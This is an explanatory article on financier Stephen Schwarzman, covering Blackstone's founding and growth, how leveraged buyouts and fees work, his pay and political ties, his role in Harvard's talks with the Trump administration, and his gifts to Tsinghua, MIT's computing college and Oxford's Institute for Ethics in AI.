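# Stephen Schwarzman: from co-founding Blackstone to funding AI ethics institutions

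## Who is Stephen Schwarzman, and how did he make his fortune?

Stephen Schwarzman, born in Philadelphia in 1947, is an American financier and the chairman, chief executive and co-founder of Blackstone. The firm is the world's largest alternative asset manager, meaning that it invests clients' money in whole companies, property, private loans and infrastructure rather than ordinary shares and bonds. At the end of September 2026 it managed $1.37 trillion of its clients' money, as Almazora reported in *Blackstone Q3 earnings* (2026). Schwarzman's share of the firm has made him one of the richest people in the world.

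Stephen Schwarzman is a financier who entered the history of AI ethics by funding some of its institutions. The Academy of Achievement's profile *Stephen A. Schwarzman* records gifts of $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a college of computing, announced in 2018, and £150 million to Oxford in 2019 for a humanities centre that houses an Institute for Ethics in AI. He made the money for both gifts in finance, most of it at Blackstone, the firm he co-founded.

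### Yale, Harvard and Lehman Brothers

Schwarzman studied psychology, sociology and anthropology at Yale, graduating in 1969. He then joined Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, a New York investment bank, knowing so little about business that he could not have said what a common stock was. He left after six months. *King of Capital* (2010), a history of Blackstone by David Carey and John Morris, retells his story of a farewell lunch at which the senior partner Bill Donaldson predicted that he would one day be president of the bank. Donaldson told Carey and Morris that he remembered neither the lunch nor the prediction, though he did remember a hardworking and promising young man. Much of the colour in accounts of Schwarzman's early career comes from Schwarzman himself, and other people who were present do not always remember events the same way.

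After serving in the Army Reserve, he went to Harvard Business School, earned his MBA in 1972 and joined Lehman Brothers, then a small private partnership that advised companies and traded securities. By his own account, he turned down Morgan Stanley because its president told him he would have to change his personality to fit in.

He describes his entry into merger work as an accident. In a 2015 interview at the Economic Club of Washington, he recalled a Friday phone call from the president of Tropicana, the orange juice company, who wanted advice on a sale planned for that weekend. Schwarzman had never handled a merger or sat in a board meeting. He flew to Florida, phoned Lehman partners in the middle of their sleep for coaching, and told the board which of three offers to take. The $488 million sale earned him a reputation within the firm. Lehman promoted him to managing director in 1978,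 at 31, and he chaired its mergers and acquisitions committee in 1983 and 1984, according to his World Economic Forum profile. Some later profiles describe him as head of global mergers. Carey and Morris rate his skill highly but add that in any given year half a dozen other Lehman bankers might bring in more fees.

Schwarzman showed this skill when he handled the sale of two Florida newspapers for the railway company CSX. The highest bid was $200 million and the next was $135 million. CSX wanted to sign, but Schwarzman kept the amounts secret and called a second round of sealed bids. The leading bidder, who had to guess how close its rivals were, raised its offer by $15 million. Ralph Schlosstein, who worked on the sale, confirms the story. Schwarzman credits himself with pioneering this kind of auction, while Carey and Morris say only that it was exceedingly rare at the time. They date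 the sale to 1982, but Schwarzman's memoir *What It Takes* (2019) puts it in 1978.

His interest in buyouts also began at Lehman. In October 1978 the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) agreed to buy Houdaille Industries, a pump maker, for $380 million, nearly all of it borrowed. Schwarzman got hold of the bond prospectus and worked out the returns, and he later compared the document to the Rosetta Stone. A few years later he advised the electronics group RCA on the sale of its greeting card business to a buyout firm for $80 million, of which the buyers put up $1 million. He told RCA that the price was too low, and sixteen months later a stock offering valued the card company at $290 million. Schwarzman and Lehman's chairman, Peter G. Peterson, pressed the bank to do such deals itself. Its executive committee refused, partly because it feared clients would see Lehman as a competitor.

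Peterson matters to everything that followed. He had been chief executive of the camera company Bell & Howell and Richard Nixon's commerce secretary, and had run Lehman since 1973. He won clients through his contacts, and Schwarzman did the deals. In the summer of 1983 Lewis Glucksman, the head of Lehman's traders, forced Peterson out. The following spring the traders lost so much money that the firm itself was in danger. On a Saturday in March 1984 Schwarzman, who was not on the board and had no authority to act for it, turned up at the door of his neighbour Peter Cohen, head of the brokerage Shearson, and asked him to buy Lehman. Shearson, which American Express owned, agreed on 11 May to pay $360 million. (Financial Advisor, in its obituary of Peterson, puts the price at about $375 million.)

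The sale of Lehman took about two months, though Schwarzman said in 2015 that he "sold the firm over the weekend". The dates in *King of Capital* are consistent with an approach over a weekend. The harsher claim that he led the revolt at Lehman is wrong. On the book's website (2018), Carey and Morris corrected an article that made this claim, pointing out that Peterson was the victim of the 1983 coup and that there was no coup in 1984.

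### The founding of Blackstone

Schwarzman made $6.5 million from his Lehman shares, but he was not free to leave. Shearson had insisted that most Lehman partners promise not to work for a competitor for three years. Schwarzman had asked Cohen to exempt him, and Cohen agreed but backed down when the other partners found out. Schwarzman and Peterson bought his release by giving up half of any fees they earned over three years from a long list of Lehman clients.

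Schwarzman and Peterson opened Blackstone on 1 October 1985 with $400,000, half from each, and one employee, Peterson's secretary. The name plays on their surnames, as *schwarz* is German for black and *petros* is Greek for stone. Carey and Morris say Schwarzman invented it, but in 2015 he credited his step-father-in-law.

Peterson became chairman and Schwarzman chief executive, which roughly continued their arrangement at Lehman. Peterson, 59, had access to boardrooms across the country, while Schwarzman, 38, carried out the work. By 1989 Schwarzman was plainly in charge. Peterson later said he had already had his turn as a chief executive and did not intend to second-guess his partner, though he kept an equal say in major decisions. Staff turnover was notoriously high in the early years, which Carey and Morris attributed partly to Schwarzman's "mercurial and demanding personality".

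The founders planned to start with merger advice, which needs almost no capital, and use the fees to get into buyouts. They wrote to more than four hundred contacts and received congratulations but no work. By early 1986, when Squibb Beech-Nut gave them their first job, a $50,000 assignment, the $400,000 had shrunk to $213,000. Their breakthrough came when CSX hired them to help it buy Sea-Land, a container shipping company, over the opposition of an investor who held 39% of the stock.

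Advisory work, however, brought in money only when clients called, while a buyout fund would pay a fee every year. Schwarzman wanted to raise $1 billion, more than any first-time fund had raised. According to Schwarzman's memoir, Peterson suggested starting with $50 million, since neither of them had ever done a buyout. Schwarzman won the argument, but investors turned them down for most of the next year. When they traveled to Atlanta to see Delta Air Lines' pension managers, the managers charged Schwarzman for his coffee and then told them they did not invest in funds of this kind. Then, over lunch in Newark, Garnett Keith of Prudential, at the time the leading lender to buyouts, offered $100 million. The Japanese broker Nikko and the General Motors pension fund each followed with the same amount.

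The fund closed on Thursday 15 October 1987. The following Monday, the American stock market fell 23%. If the lawyers had needed another week, many investors would surely have pulled out.

Accounts differ on the size of the fund. Carey and Morris put it at about $635 million. Schwarzman wrote "close to $800 million" in his memoir, and when an interviewer said $750 million in 2015, he corrected the figure to $850 million. Money that arrived after the October closing might explain part of the gap. The book and the memoir also disagree about how much the founders raised in Japan ($175 million or $325 million) and who secured $35 million from Jack Welch, the head of General Electric. In the book, Peterson runs into Welch at a party and calls him the next morning, but in the memoir Schwarzman makes the call. The two accounts agree on the order of events and the main investors. Where they differ,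 the memoir tends to have the larger number and give Schwarzman the larger role.

### How a buyout firm earns money

Private equity firms pool money from pension funds and other large investors to buy whole companies and sell them later at a profit. Their classic method is the leveraged buyout, in which most of the purchase price is borrowed and the acquired company must repay the debt.

Suppose a fund buys a company for $100 million. It puts in $30 million, and the company borrows the other $70 million. Over five years the company's earnings cover the interest and pay off $20 million of the loan, and the fund then sells the company for $130 million. After repaying the remaining $50 million of debt, the fund has $80 million, a gain of $50 million on its $30 million, or 167%. A buyer who had paid the whole $100 million in cash would have made 50%, including the $20 million that didn't go toward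 a loan, plus whatever the company saved in interest. Debt magnifies losses in the same way. If the company's value drops to $70 million before it has repaid anything, the cash buyer has lost 30% and the fund has lost its entire $30 million. Companies can also deduct interest from taxable profit, which Carey and Morris describe as a huge subsidy from the taxpayer.

The people who run the fund put up little of this money but earn from it in two ways. Suppose investors have committed $300 million and the fund makes ten purchases like the profitable one above. Blackstone's first fund charged a management fee of 1.5% of committed capital, which here comes to $4.5 million a year whether the investments do well or badly. The ten sales produce a profit of $500 million, and the managers keep a share known as carried interest, usually 20%, which here is $100 million. (This example doesn't subtract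 fees from the money available to invest.) The companies that Blackstone bought also paid it advisory fees and reimbursed its costs.

Prudential invested its $100 million on the condition, which later became standard, that Blackstone take no profit until investors had earned 9% a year, compounded. Until then, managers took their 20% on each successful deal even if the fund as a whole lost money. In the example, the 9% hurdle is about $162 million over five years, and the fund clears it easily. A mediocre fund would not, and its managers would earn only the management fee. That fee is still very good income on a large fund, which is one reason buyout firms try to raise large funds.

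### From buyouts to a listed company

Blackstone's early deals had mixed results. The firm bought U.S. Steel's railways and barges during a strike, reasoning that the strike was bound to end. Schwarzman says the deal returned 24 times the money. On their book's website, Carey and Morris do not vouch for that multiple, but they count the deal among those that made the firm credible. Soon afterwards, Blackstone invested in Edgcomb Steel, a metals company that nearly missed its first debt payment. "I made a mistake," Schwarzman said of the deal, according to Fortune. Blackstone lost essentially all the money it had invested.

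Blackstone expanded further beyond buyouts than other buyout firms did. The founders brought in specialists to build new businesses within the firm and gave them generous stakes. This approach sometimes failed. The partners lost a bond business that Larry Fink had built there in a dispute over money. That business became BlackRock, which is now far larger than Blackstone by assets.

Blackstone moved into hedge funds in 1990 with a spare $100 million from a Japanese investor, which it had to pay back after seven years. Schwarzman gave all of it to Julian Robertson, a star hedge fund manager, to invest. Clients asked how the partners invested their own money, and then wanted to join in. By 2015, Blackstone's business of placing clients' money with outside managers had grown to about $65 billion.

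Blackstone moved into property in 1991, when a federal agency was auctioning real estate left over from the collapse of hundreds of savings banks and few buyers could borrow. It first bought a group of apartment blocks in Little Rock, Arkansas, that were less than five years old and 80% let. Schwarzman, who admits he had no idea how to price a building, won with a bid at which the rents would yield 16% a year before any borrowing. Blackstone started a credit business, which lends to companies, in 1998 and expanded it in 2008 by buying the lender GSO for about $1 billion.

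Blackstone went public in June 2007. Most of the proceeds went to the firm's top executives, whereas most companies go public to raise money for expansion, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG Among Winners in Blackstone Group's Giant IPO* (2007). Schwarzman earned $398 million in 2006 and received $684 million for the shares he sold in the offering, according to the synopsis of *King of Capital* on AbeBooks. He kept most of his stake. Peterson, by then semi-retired, sold shares for $1.9 billion.

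Asked in 2015 why he had taken Blackstone public, Schwarzman first said that his ageing partner, Peterson, would otherwise have had to give up his stake at book value, "which was nothing". He also said that he had sensed trouble coming and wanted permanent capital to survive it. The first reason fits where the money went better than the second. But it does not quite explain everything, because Peterson did not at first favour the listing, a detail that Primack took from the book in *Thanks Paul Allen!* (2010).

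Blackstone lost more than $500 million in the third quarter of 2008, and its share price fell to a fraction of its IPO price. Many thought Hilton, the hotel group Blackstone had agreed to buy in July 2007 for what Schwarzman remembers as $27 billion, was heading for bankruptcy. Blackstone kept Hilton, bought back some of its debt cheaply, and by Schwarzman's estimate made about $12 billion on the deal.

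Blackstone managed $333 billion in 2015 and passed $1 trillion in July 2023, the first firm of its kind to do so. The growth has come largely from insurance money, credit and infrastructure rather than buyouts. These businesses carry lower risk and lower returns but take in very large sums. Clients added $63.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $35.8 billion in credit and insurance and $12.6 billion in private equity. Blackstone's earnings now come mainly from steady fees. In that quarter, its fee-related earnings were $1.57 billion, while its net profit from selling investments was $331.5 million.

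### Pay, wealth and succession

Schwarzman took home $1.24 billion for 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone's Schwarzman Reaped Near-Record $1.24 Billion in 2025* (2026), which is based on Blackstone's annual filing.

| Source of income, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary | $350,000 |
| Incentive fees and carried interest (approximate) | $125.6 million |
| Dividends on a stake of roughly 20% | $1.1 billion |

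Schwarzman's salary, which Fortune (2026) called "relatively meager", made up a negligible share of his income. Carried interest, the most politically contested part of private equity pay, contributed about a tenth at most. Nearly nine-tenths came from owning a fifth of Blackstone, so his annual income depends mainly on the company's profits and how much of them it pays out.

His wealth has the same source. In March 2025 his shares were worth roughly $37 billion, according to The Star's *Blackstone's Schwarzman earns over US$1bil again* (2025). Forbes put his whole fortune above $50 billion in October 2025, Bloomberg at about $44.2 billion in February 2026, and Fortune at around $45 billion that June. These estimates move with the share price.

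Schwarzman is now 79. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president and chief operating officer, is his expected successor. The Star described Gray in 2025 as the heir apparent and said that he already ran the firm day to day. Gray's daily role does not by itself mean that a change at the top is close, because Schwarzman had years earlier recruited an outsider to handle daily management and stayed on as chief executive. Schwarzman still held both of his titles when Blackstone published its results on 22 October 2026, and Reuters still called Gray president on 3 November in *Blackstone president says more tech sector fundraising ahead* (2026).

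## What public roles and earlier gifts came before AI?

Until 2008 Schwarzman was better known for spending money than for giving it away. His public roles were typical of a rich New Yorker who liked the arts. He chaired the Kennedy Center, the national performing arts centre in Washington, from 2004 to 2010, and was a trustee of the Frick Collection and the New York Public Library. Early in 2008 the New Yorker ran a profile that described him as an "easy target for critics of Wall Street greed", listed homes he had bought for a total of $90 million and suggested that his giving did not match his wealth. A month later he committed $100 million to the library, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘The Path to a Better Life’* (2019) recounts. The New Yorker had already hinted that a large gift was coming, so the profile is very unlikely to have prompted it.

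### The library, Yale and Abington

Over the next ten years, Schwarzman made three more gifts of the same kind, each paying for a large, visible project at an institution that was already well known or that he had attended.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | What the money was for | Use of his name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | New York Public Library | $100 million | Renovating the main building, and other programmes | The main building |
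| 2013 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | $100 million | Founding a master's programme | The programme and its college |
| 2015 | Yale University | $150 million | Turning a historic dining hall into a campus centre | The centre |
| 2018 | Abington School District | $25 million | Renovations and a science and technology centre | The high school, until people objected |

These four gifts came to $375 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy counted $797.5 million in gifts by Schwarzman from 2008 to 2018, and the four make up about 85% of that total excluding his two 2018 gifts for computing and AI. The largest remaining gift was the $40 million he and his wife gave in 2015 to a fund that helps children from low-income families attend Catholic schools in New York. He also gave $10 million that year towards the expansion of the Kennedy Center.

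Schwarzman told the Chronicle that he likes "to do big things and create new structures that change paradigms". Amy Stursberg, his closest adviser on philanthropy, said that when people ask which field interests him, as they often do, she answers "transformation". That word describes the size of his gifts better than their subjects. By 2017, much of the money had gone to education, but there was no reason to expect a gift for computing. Stursberg said that five years earlier she would not have believed he would give $350 million for AI.

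Schwarzman chose some of his gifts for personal reasons. He told the Chronicle that he had known no one at Yale when he arrived and spent much of a "pretty lonely" first year reading in one of the buildings his gift later renovated. He credited his schooling in Abington, a suburb of Philadelphia, with preparing him for Yale and changing his life.

In 2004, Schwarzman paid for the football stadium at Abington's high school, which carries his name. He pledged the school another $25 million in 2018, and in return the school board approved an agreement to rename it Abington Schwarzman High. Parents and alumni were angry when they found out. Schwarzman gave up the new name and several other conditions, and made the gift anyway.

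"I wasn't looking to create problems," he said afterwards. He told the Chronicle that the school had asked him for help, that he was glad to give it, and that the gift "was never about naming". That last claim is hard to reconcile with an agreement that included the new name. But he paid the full $25 million without getting the name, so it cannot have been his only reason. The Abington gift probably differed from his others because it went to a public school, which local taxpayers support, and many of them felt that its name belonged to the town. Donors' names are common at private universities such as Yale, where few people expect a vote on the matter.

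### A Rhodes Scholarship in Beijing

Unlike the other gifts, the Tsinghua gift created a new institution, Schwarzman Scholars. Schwarzman modelled the one-year master's programme in global affairs on the Rhodes Scholarship, which has brought students from abroad to Oxford since 1903.

Schwarzman became involved in Tsinghua University's scholars programme through the advisory board of its School of Economics and Management. He served on the board with other foreign and Chinese executives, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, who later helped to interest him in AI. By Schwarzman's account, the university made the first approach in the autumn of 2010, when its president, Gu Binglin, asked whether he would help with a programme for "global scholars". A delegation visited him in New York the next year, but both sides put the plan on hold until Tsinghua had new leaders and the financial crisis had eased.

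Schwarzman met Gu's successor, Chen Jining, in Paris in 2012 and told him the programme should have its own building. He wanted students to travel around China with their professors and each to have a mentor in their field. The programme should be free for students, run in English, and last one year rather than two or three. He told Chen he wanted the same people who apply for the Rhodes Scholarship, and all of this was meant to remove reasons for a strong student to say no. He announced the programme in spring 2013 at the Great Hall of the People, the seat of China's national legislature, with $100 million of his own money and a campaign to raise $200 million more.

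Schwarzman said he chose China because he expected American populism to turn on it. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy he had been sure that Americans would sooner or later "run out of targets for their frustrations", and that China would be next because its economy was doing relatively well. The scholars would explain China to the rest of the world and the rest of the world to China. By early 2019, with a trade war under way, he said the backlash had come sooner than he expected. He declined to say whether Trump had helped to bring it on.

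Schwarzman gave this account in 2019, after events had already borne it out. He also had business reasons to want the two countries on good terms. China's sovereign wealth fund bought shares in Blackstone when the firm went public in 2007, and it invests in Blackstone's funds. His explanation may still be true, but he might have made the same gift even if he had not feared populism.

#### How the programme works

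Applicants do not need a nomination from their university, unlike applicants for many similar scholarships. The selectors look for leadership, academic achievement and a commitment to understanding between cultures. The Institute of International Education, the American body that administers the Fulbright scholarships, initially ran selection for American and international candidates, but the programme's own admissions staff now do this. Candidates from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan apply earlier and through a separate system. About 40% of the scholars come from the United States, 20% from China and 40% from other countries.

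The scholars live and study together in Schwarzman College, on the Tsinghua campus. Robert A. M. Stern, then dean of Yale's architecture school, designed the building. The core courses cover leadership, global affairs and China. Stursberg directs the programme. Schwarzman chairs it and recruited an advisory board with many former statesmen, most of them honorary members, including Tony Blair, Condoleezza Rice and Henry Kissinger.

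The programme was selective from the start, admitting 111 of about 3,050 applicants (3.6%) to its first class. In early 2019 it was getting more than 2,800 applications a year for fewer than 150 places, an acceptance rate of about 5% at most. It now admits between 100 and 200 people a year. Schwarzman had planned on 200, which would have produced 10,000 alumni in 50 years, including future heads of government. At 150 a year, reaching 10,000 would take about 67 years.

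The fundraising campaign met its first goal by the summer of 2014, and Tsinghua raised the target to $350 million and soon afterwards to $400 million. Peking University, Tsinghua's great rival, had announced a similar programme that spring, the Yenching Academy, and the two competed for money and students. By early 2019 Schwarzman Scholars had an endowment of $579 million, much of it from multinational companies. Schwarzman's own gift equals about a sixth of that sum. Charles Conn, who had run the Rhodes Scholarships, joked that whether Rhodes or Schwarzman Scholars was richer in a given week depended mainly on the exchange rate of the pound.

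#### Criticism of its ties to the Communist Party

In May 2013, within weeks of the programme's announcement, the South China Morning Post reported concerns that Beijing might interfere with the teaching. In January 2020 the journalist Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian wrote about the programme's links to the Chinese Communist Party in an Atlantic article, *The Moral Hazard of Dealing With China*. Those links include ties to the United Front Work Department, the Party body that cultivates influential people outside the Party, in China and abroad.

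Some contact of this sort is to be expected, because Tsinghua is a state university and the Party has a committee in every Chinese state university. The United Front link is more troubling, because such a department would be interested in a college whose students were selected as future leaders.

Schwarzman defends the programme by arguing that people who are going to explain China have to know it from the inside. Alina Luk, a Stanford graduate from Hong Kong who was in the first class, made a similar argument in 2019, saying that the political climate "highlights the need for a program like this". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the programme should not be in Beijing at all, but it does not address the narrower worry that Party bodies could influence what the scholars hear and whom they meet.

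### Advising presidents

Schwarzman had dealings with Russia's government as well as China's. In September 2011 the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investment fund, listed him as a member of its international advisory board. He is a Republican who calls himself centre-right and favours lower taxes and less government spending. He raised $100,000 for George W. Bush and backed Mitt Romney in 2012.

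Schwarzman made his best-known political remark in August 2010, when he compared the Obama administration's plan to raise taxes on carried interest, including his own, to Hitler's invasion of Poland. He later apologised. But in 2012 Obama asked him to help broker a budget agreement with Republicans in Congress, and later wrote a message of support for Schwarzman Scholars.

Schwarzman got much closer to Donald Trump. After the 2016 election he helped assemble the President's Strategic and Policy Forum, a group of chief executives who would advise Trump on jobs and growth, and he chaired it in 2017. The forum first met that February, and its members included Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, Mary Barra of General Motors and Elon Musk. Musk resigned in June, when Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, and others left in August over Trump's comments on a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville,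 Virginia. On 16 August the remaining executives agreed during a conference call to dissolve the forum, but before they could announce it, Trump said on Twitter that he was disbanding it.

Schwarzman answered criticism of his work for Trump in a letter to the students then at Schwarzman College. He argued that "having influence and providing sound advice is a good thing", even when it brings criticism or calls for some sacrifice. The argument is reasonable if the adviser has influence. The forum is weak evidence that Schwarzman did, since it lasted about six months and failed to keep Trump in the Paris agreement, which was the issue that led Musk to leave.

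His political donations grew over the same period. He gave $33.5 million to Republican candidates and groups in the 2020 election cycle, including $15 million to a fund allied with Mitch McConnell, the party's Senate leader, and $3 million to a pro-Trump group. In the 2024 cycle he gave about $40 million, which made him the twelfth-largest donor in the country. These are very large sums in politics, but the $40 million equals about 4% of what he received from Blackstone in 2024, and both cycles together come to less than half of what he gave Yale.

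In 2022 Schwarzman broke with Trump, saying that he would not support another Trump presidential campaign and that the Republican Party should turn to "a new generation of leaders". He endorsed Trump again in May 2024, calling it a "vote for change". In October 2025 the White House listed him as a donor to its new ballroom. By then he was using his access to Trump on behalf of a university.

### The Harvard talks

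The Trump administration had accused Harvard of tolerating antisemitism on campus, and in March 2025 it put $9 billion of federal funding under review. In April it demanded federal oversight of hiring, admissions and student discipline. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, refused three days later, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026). The administration then froze research grants and tried to stop the university from enrolling international students. Harvard sued and won in the lower courts, but it depends on federal research money and kept negotiating.

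Schwarzman, a graduate of Harvard Business School, joined Harvard's talks with the Trump administration in September 2025. A New York Times story, reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2025), reported that he was helping to shape the final terms of a deal and had become Harvard's lead voice in calls with officials. At the end of that month, Trump announced that the two sides had reached a deal. "All you have to do is paper it," he told his education secretary, Linda McMahon, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Close to Finalizing $500 Million Harvard Deal*. Harvard was to put $500 million into trade schools.

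Nobody signed the deal. Hard-liners in the administration wanted $200 million of the money to go straight to the government, and Harvard refused because it thought this would compromise its independence. In January 2026 Trump ran into Schwarzman at the World Economic Forum in Davos and asked him to call about the deal. They spoke the following week, and Trump said he would drop the $200 million if that would settle things. McMahon separately told Schwarzman much the same. These details come from officials on both sides who spoke anonymously for *Trump is said to have dropped demand for cash from Harvard* (2026), a New York Times story. Schwarzman declined to comment.

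The concession lasted about six hours after the Times reported it. Shortly before midnight, Trump called the story wrong, demanded $1 billion in damages and said the investigations of Harvard should be criminal. Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump demands $1 billion from Harvard, accusing it of ‘behaving very badly’* that Trump also dismissed the trade school plan as "wholly inadequate" and that the earlier deal appeared to have collapsed. McMahon had made the same offer as Trump, so it was probably genuine and Schwarzman probably did carry it to Harvard, but he could not make Trump stand by it in public.

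Harvard's leaders had become warier too. The administration had made new requests of Brown and the University of Pennsylvania after both signed agreements, and Harvard's leaders had seen that Harvard could survive without an agreement. In late September 2026 Penny Pritzker, who leads Harvard's top governing board, said she had not met members of the administration recently but was open to it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Pritzker Says She is Open to Meeting with White House Officials* (2026).

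The dispute is now mainly in the courts. In early October 2026, a federal appeals court heard the government's challenges to Harvard's two victories, on research funding and on international students. Government lawyers argued that the dispute over restoring the grants belonged in a different court (Moody, 2026, *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*). About $2.7 billion in grants depends on the funding case. On 2 November, another judge dismissed a Justice Department suit for Harvard's admissions records because the department had skipped required steps before suing. The government can refile the suit (Rahman, 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*). More than a year after Schwarzman joined the talks, there is still no settlement, and Harvard got its grants back through a court order.

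## How did he come to fund computing at MIT and AI ethics at Oxford?

Schwarzman came to AI through Schwarzman Scholars. He travelled to China repeatedly for the programme and first heard about the technology at length there. The programme also brought him together with the president of MIT. Before that, he had shown little interest in funding science. After the MIT gift, the Yale Daily News (2018) reported that he had declined a 2013 proposal from Yale's president to fund research there.

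### The bus ride and the talks with MIT

On a bus in Beijing in 2015, Schwarzman sat by chance next to Jack Ma, the co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba. Ma told him that AI would soon change drug development, education and the way people in every industry work, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal article that Blackstone has reprinted. In Forbes' 2019 article *Why Blackstone Cofounder Steve Schwarzman Donated $188 Million To Support The Humanities*, Schwarzman said that traffic had held the bus up for 90 minutes and that Ma had also warned of "huge unemployment as you replace people with machines". If he remembered this correctly, he learned of the danger to jobs in the same conversation that got him interested in AI.

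He went on to question technology executives he knew, and eventually Rafael Reif, an electrical engineer who was then MIT's president. Accounts of how they met differ slightly. The New York Times reported in *MIT plans college for artificial intelligence, backed by $1 billion* (2018) that they first met in 2015, when Schwarzman was setting up the scholarship programme, and talked about AI over the next few years when they crossed paths in New York and Davos. A Blackstone spokesman also gave the year as 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that they first met at Davos. The Wall Street Journal reported that they discussed AI a year after the bus ride, at a meeting about Schwarzman Scholars. Most of these details are consistent if they met in 2015 and began discussing AI in 2016, but where they first met remains unclear.

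Schwarzman asked Reif why AI had not taken off yet. Reif answered that computers were only just becoming powerful enough to put the theory into practice, and that the use of AI would now spread quickly. Schwarzman thought he saw this happening in China in 2017 and 2018, on frequent trips to raise money for the scholarships. He met young founders who had made fortunes from AI start-ups, and he heard about a used-car company that used AI to evaluate its cars. He came home worried that the United States was falling behind. This is weak evidence for judging which country leads in a technology, and Schwarzman has never claimed technical expertise. It is also a little odd that he formed this view while raising money for a programme meant to ease relations between the two countries.

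Schwarzman later wrote that he had "helped conceptualize" the MIT college. In his speech at the opening of the college's building, Reif gave MIT more of the credit (Reif, 2024, *Schwarzman College of Computing Building Dedication*). He recalled that MIT's leaders began planning in 2016 because more and more students wanted to study computing. They estimated that they would have to double the computer science faculty. In the autumn of 2017, the seven MIT professors who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, called for a new school of computing in an open letter. Reif did not ask Schwarzman for support until January 2018, and he did so "gingerly".

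Schwarzman said yes in principle. Reif compared the months that followed to walking a tightrope, because the faculty might reject the plan and disappoint Schwarzman, or embrace it only for him to lose interest. MIT consulted several hundred faculty members. Reif also made his case over lunch at Schwarzman's holiday house in St Tropez. Schwarzman's first reaction to the sum was "Well, that is a big number", but he agreed in June.

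Reif's account of MIT's own planning is more believable because he was speaking at a ceremony held partly to thank Schwarzman, where he had reason, if anything, to exaggerate the donor's role. Schwarzman's contribution, apart from the money, was to press for a larger plan and for more attention to ethics and jobs. Reif confirmed in the same speech that the social and ethical side had mattered particularly to Schwarzman.

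### What the Harvard and MIT gifts were for

Schwarzman's first gift for AI was a small one of $5 million to Harvard Business School. The school announced it on 24 September 2018, Greason reported in *$5 Million Donation to Harvard Business School Will Fund Case Studies*. It planned to use the money to help its faculty write case studies about AI's effects on companies and markets. Case studies are accounts of real business decisions that students discuss in class.

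Three weeks later, on 15 October, MIT announced the College of Computing. Schwarzman's $350 million was the largest contribution to a plan costing about $1 billion. MIT had raised another $300 million and still had to find the rest. MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future* describes what the whole sum was to buy:

- 50 new faculty posts, which would nearly double MIT's capacity in computing and AI. The college would have 25 of them to itself and share the other 25 with departments across the university.
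- A new building, due in 2022.
- Teaching and research on ethics and policy, including new courses, graduate fellowships in ethics and AI, small grants to start faculty projects, and public forums.

The shared posts were meant to help people whose work crosses fields get permanent jobs. Departments usually decide whom to hire and promote, and a historian who analyses texts with AI may look too much like a computer scientist to the history department and not technical enough to the computer scientists. Reif wanted MIT to produce "bilinguals", his word for people who know both a field such as history or biology and the computing that can be applied to it.

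MIT did not say in the announcement which of these things Schwarzman's money would pay for, or how much of the billion would go to ethics. Most of the plan was about expanding computing, so Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) described only part of the MIT college in calling it "another centre set up to study the ethics of artificial intelligence".

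### How a humanities building came to include AI ethics

Oxford approached Schwarzman at almost the same time as MIT did. In December 2017 its vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, asked him to help pay for a building that would bring the university's scattered humanities departments together. He told her the plan was not ambitious enough and the performance spaces were too small. Richardson replied that Oxford had scaled it back because it doubted it could raise the money, and he told her to design the building the university needed.

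The AI institute was Schwarzman's idea. During the talks, he proposed that Oxford use its strength in the humanities to study the ethics of AI. Forbes reported that the university hesitated at first and then agreed. So he influenced the subject of the Oxford gift more than that of the MIT gift, since MIT was already planning to expand in AI when it asked him for money.

Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, turned the proposal into a design. He had founded the Open Data Institute, which promotes responsible use of data, with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Richardson emailed him that a possible donor had read his book about living with smart machines, probably *The Digital Ape*, published in 2018, and wanted to meet him. Shadbolt then helped work out the concept for the institute, and by December 2019 the university had appointed him to oversee its development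 (University of Oxford, 2019). The Institute for Ethics in AI calls him its "founding architect".

On 19 June 2019, Oxford announced the £150 million gift, which it described as its largest since the Renaissance. According to the University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, the money would create a centre for seven areas of study, from English and history to music and theology, with a shared library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat auditorium. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which the announcement called "planned", would be part of the philosophy faculty and housed in the centre.

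Only part of Schwarzman's £150 million gift to Oxford was for AI ethics, though some news coverage gave a different impression. The Associated Press story, *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies* (Kirka, 2019), opened by describing the whole sum as a gift for the institute and mentioned the humanities building afterwards. The Independent's *Trump-supporting billionaire gives Oxford University £150m to help stop AI destroying humanity* explained under its headline that only part of the money was for AI ethics. Nobody appears to have published how large that part was, but it was probably small, because a research institute within one faculty costs far less than a building for seven areas of study with a concert hall.

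### His two reasons

Schwarzman gave the same two reasons for these gifts from the start: the United States must not fall behind China, and society must prepare for the harm AI could do.

Schwarzman wanted the MIT gift to make the United States more competitive. "I think we've been lagging, for whatever reason," he told the New York Times in October 2018. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he hoped the gift would start an arms race among universities, and perhaps a "Sputnik moment" in which the federal government would put serious money into AI and quantum computing. (The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 shocked the United States into spending heavily on science.) "This is something where you do not want to be second," he said. MIT News' *For founders of new college of computing, the human element is paramount* reported that at the college's launch in February 2019 he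 described his aim as "taking U.S. competitiveness and really punching it up".

Schwarzman said of AI in MIT's announcement that "left unchecked, these technologies could ultimately hurt more people than they help". He worried most about jobs, and told the Wall Street Journal reporter Douglas Belkin that AI might displace far more people than it created jobs for. He told Forbes that if machines put large numbers of people out of work, tax revenues would fall, social costs would rise and people would vote differently, which could undermine liberal democracy. Governments usually make rules after a crisis, but he thought this one was certain enough to justify making them beforehand. He often cited the internet, whose inventors had not foreseen cyberbullying or fake news.

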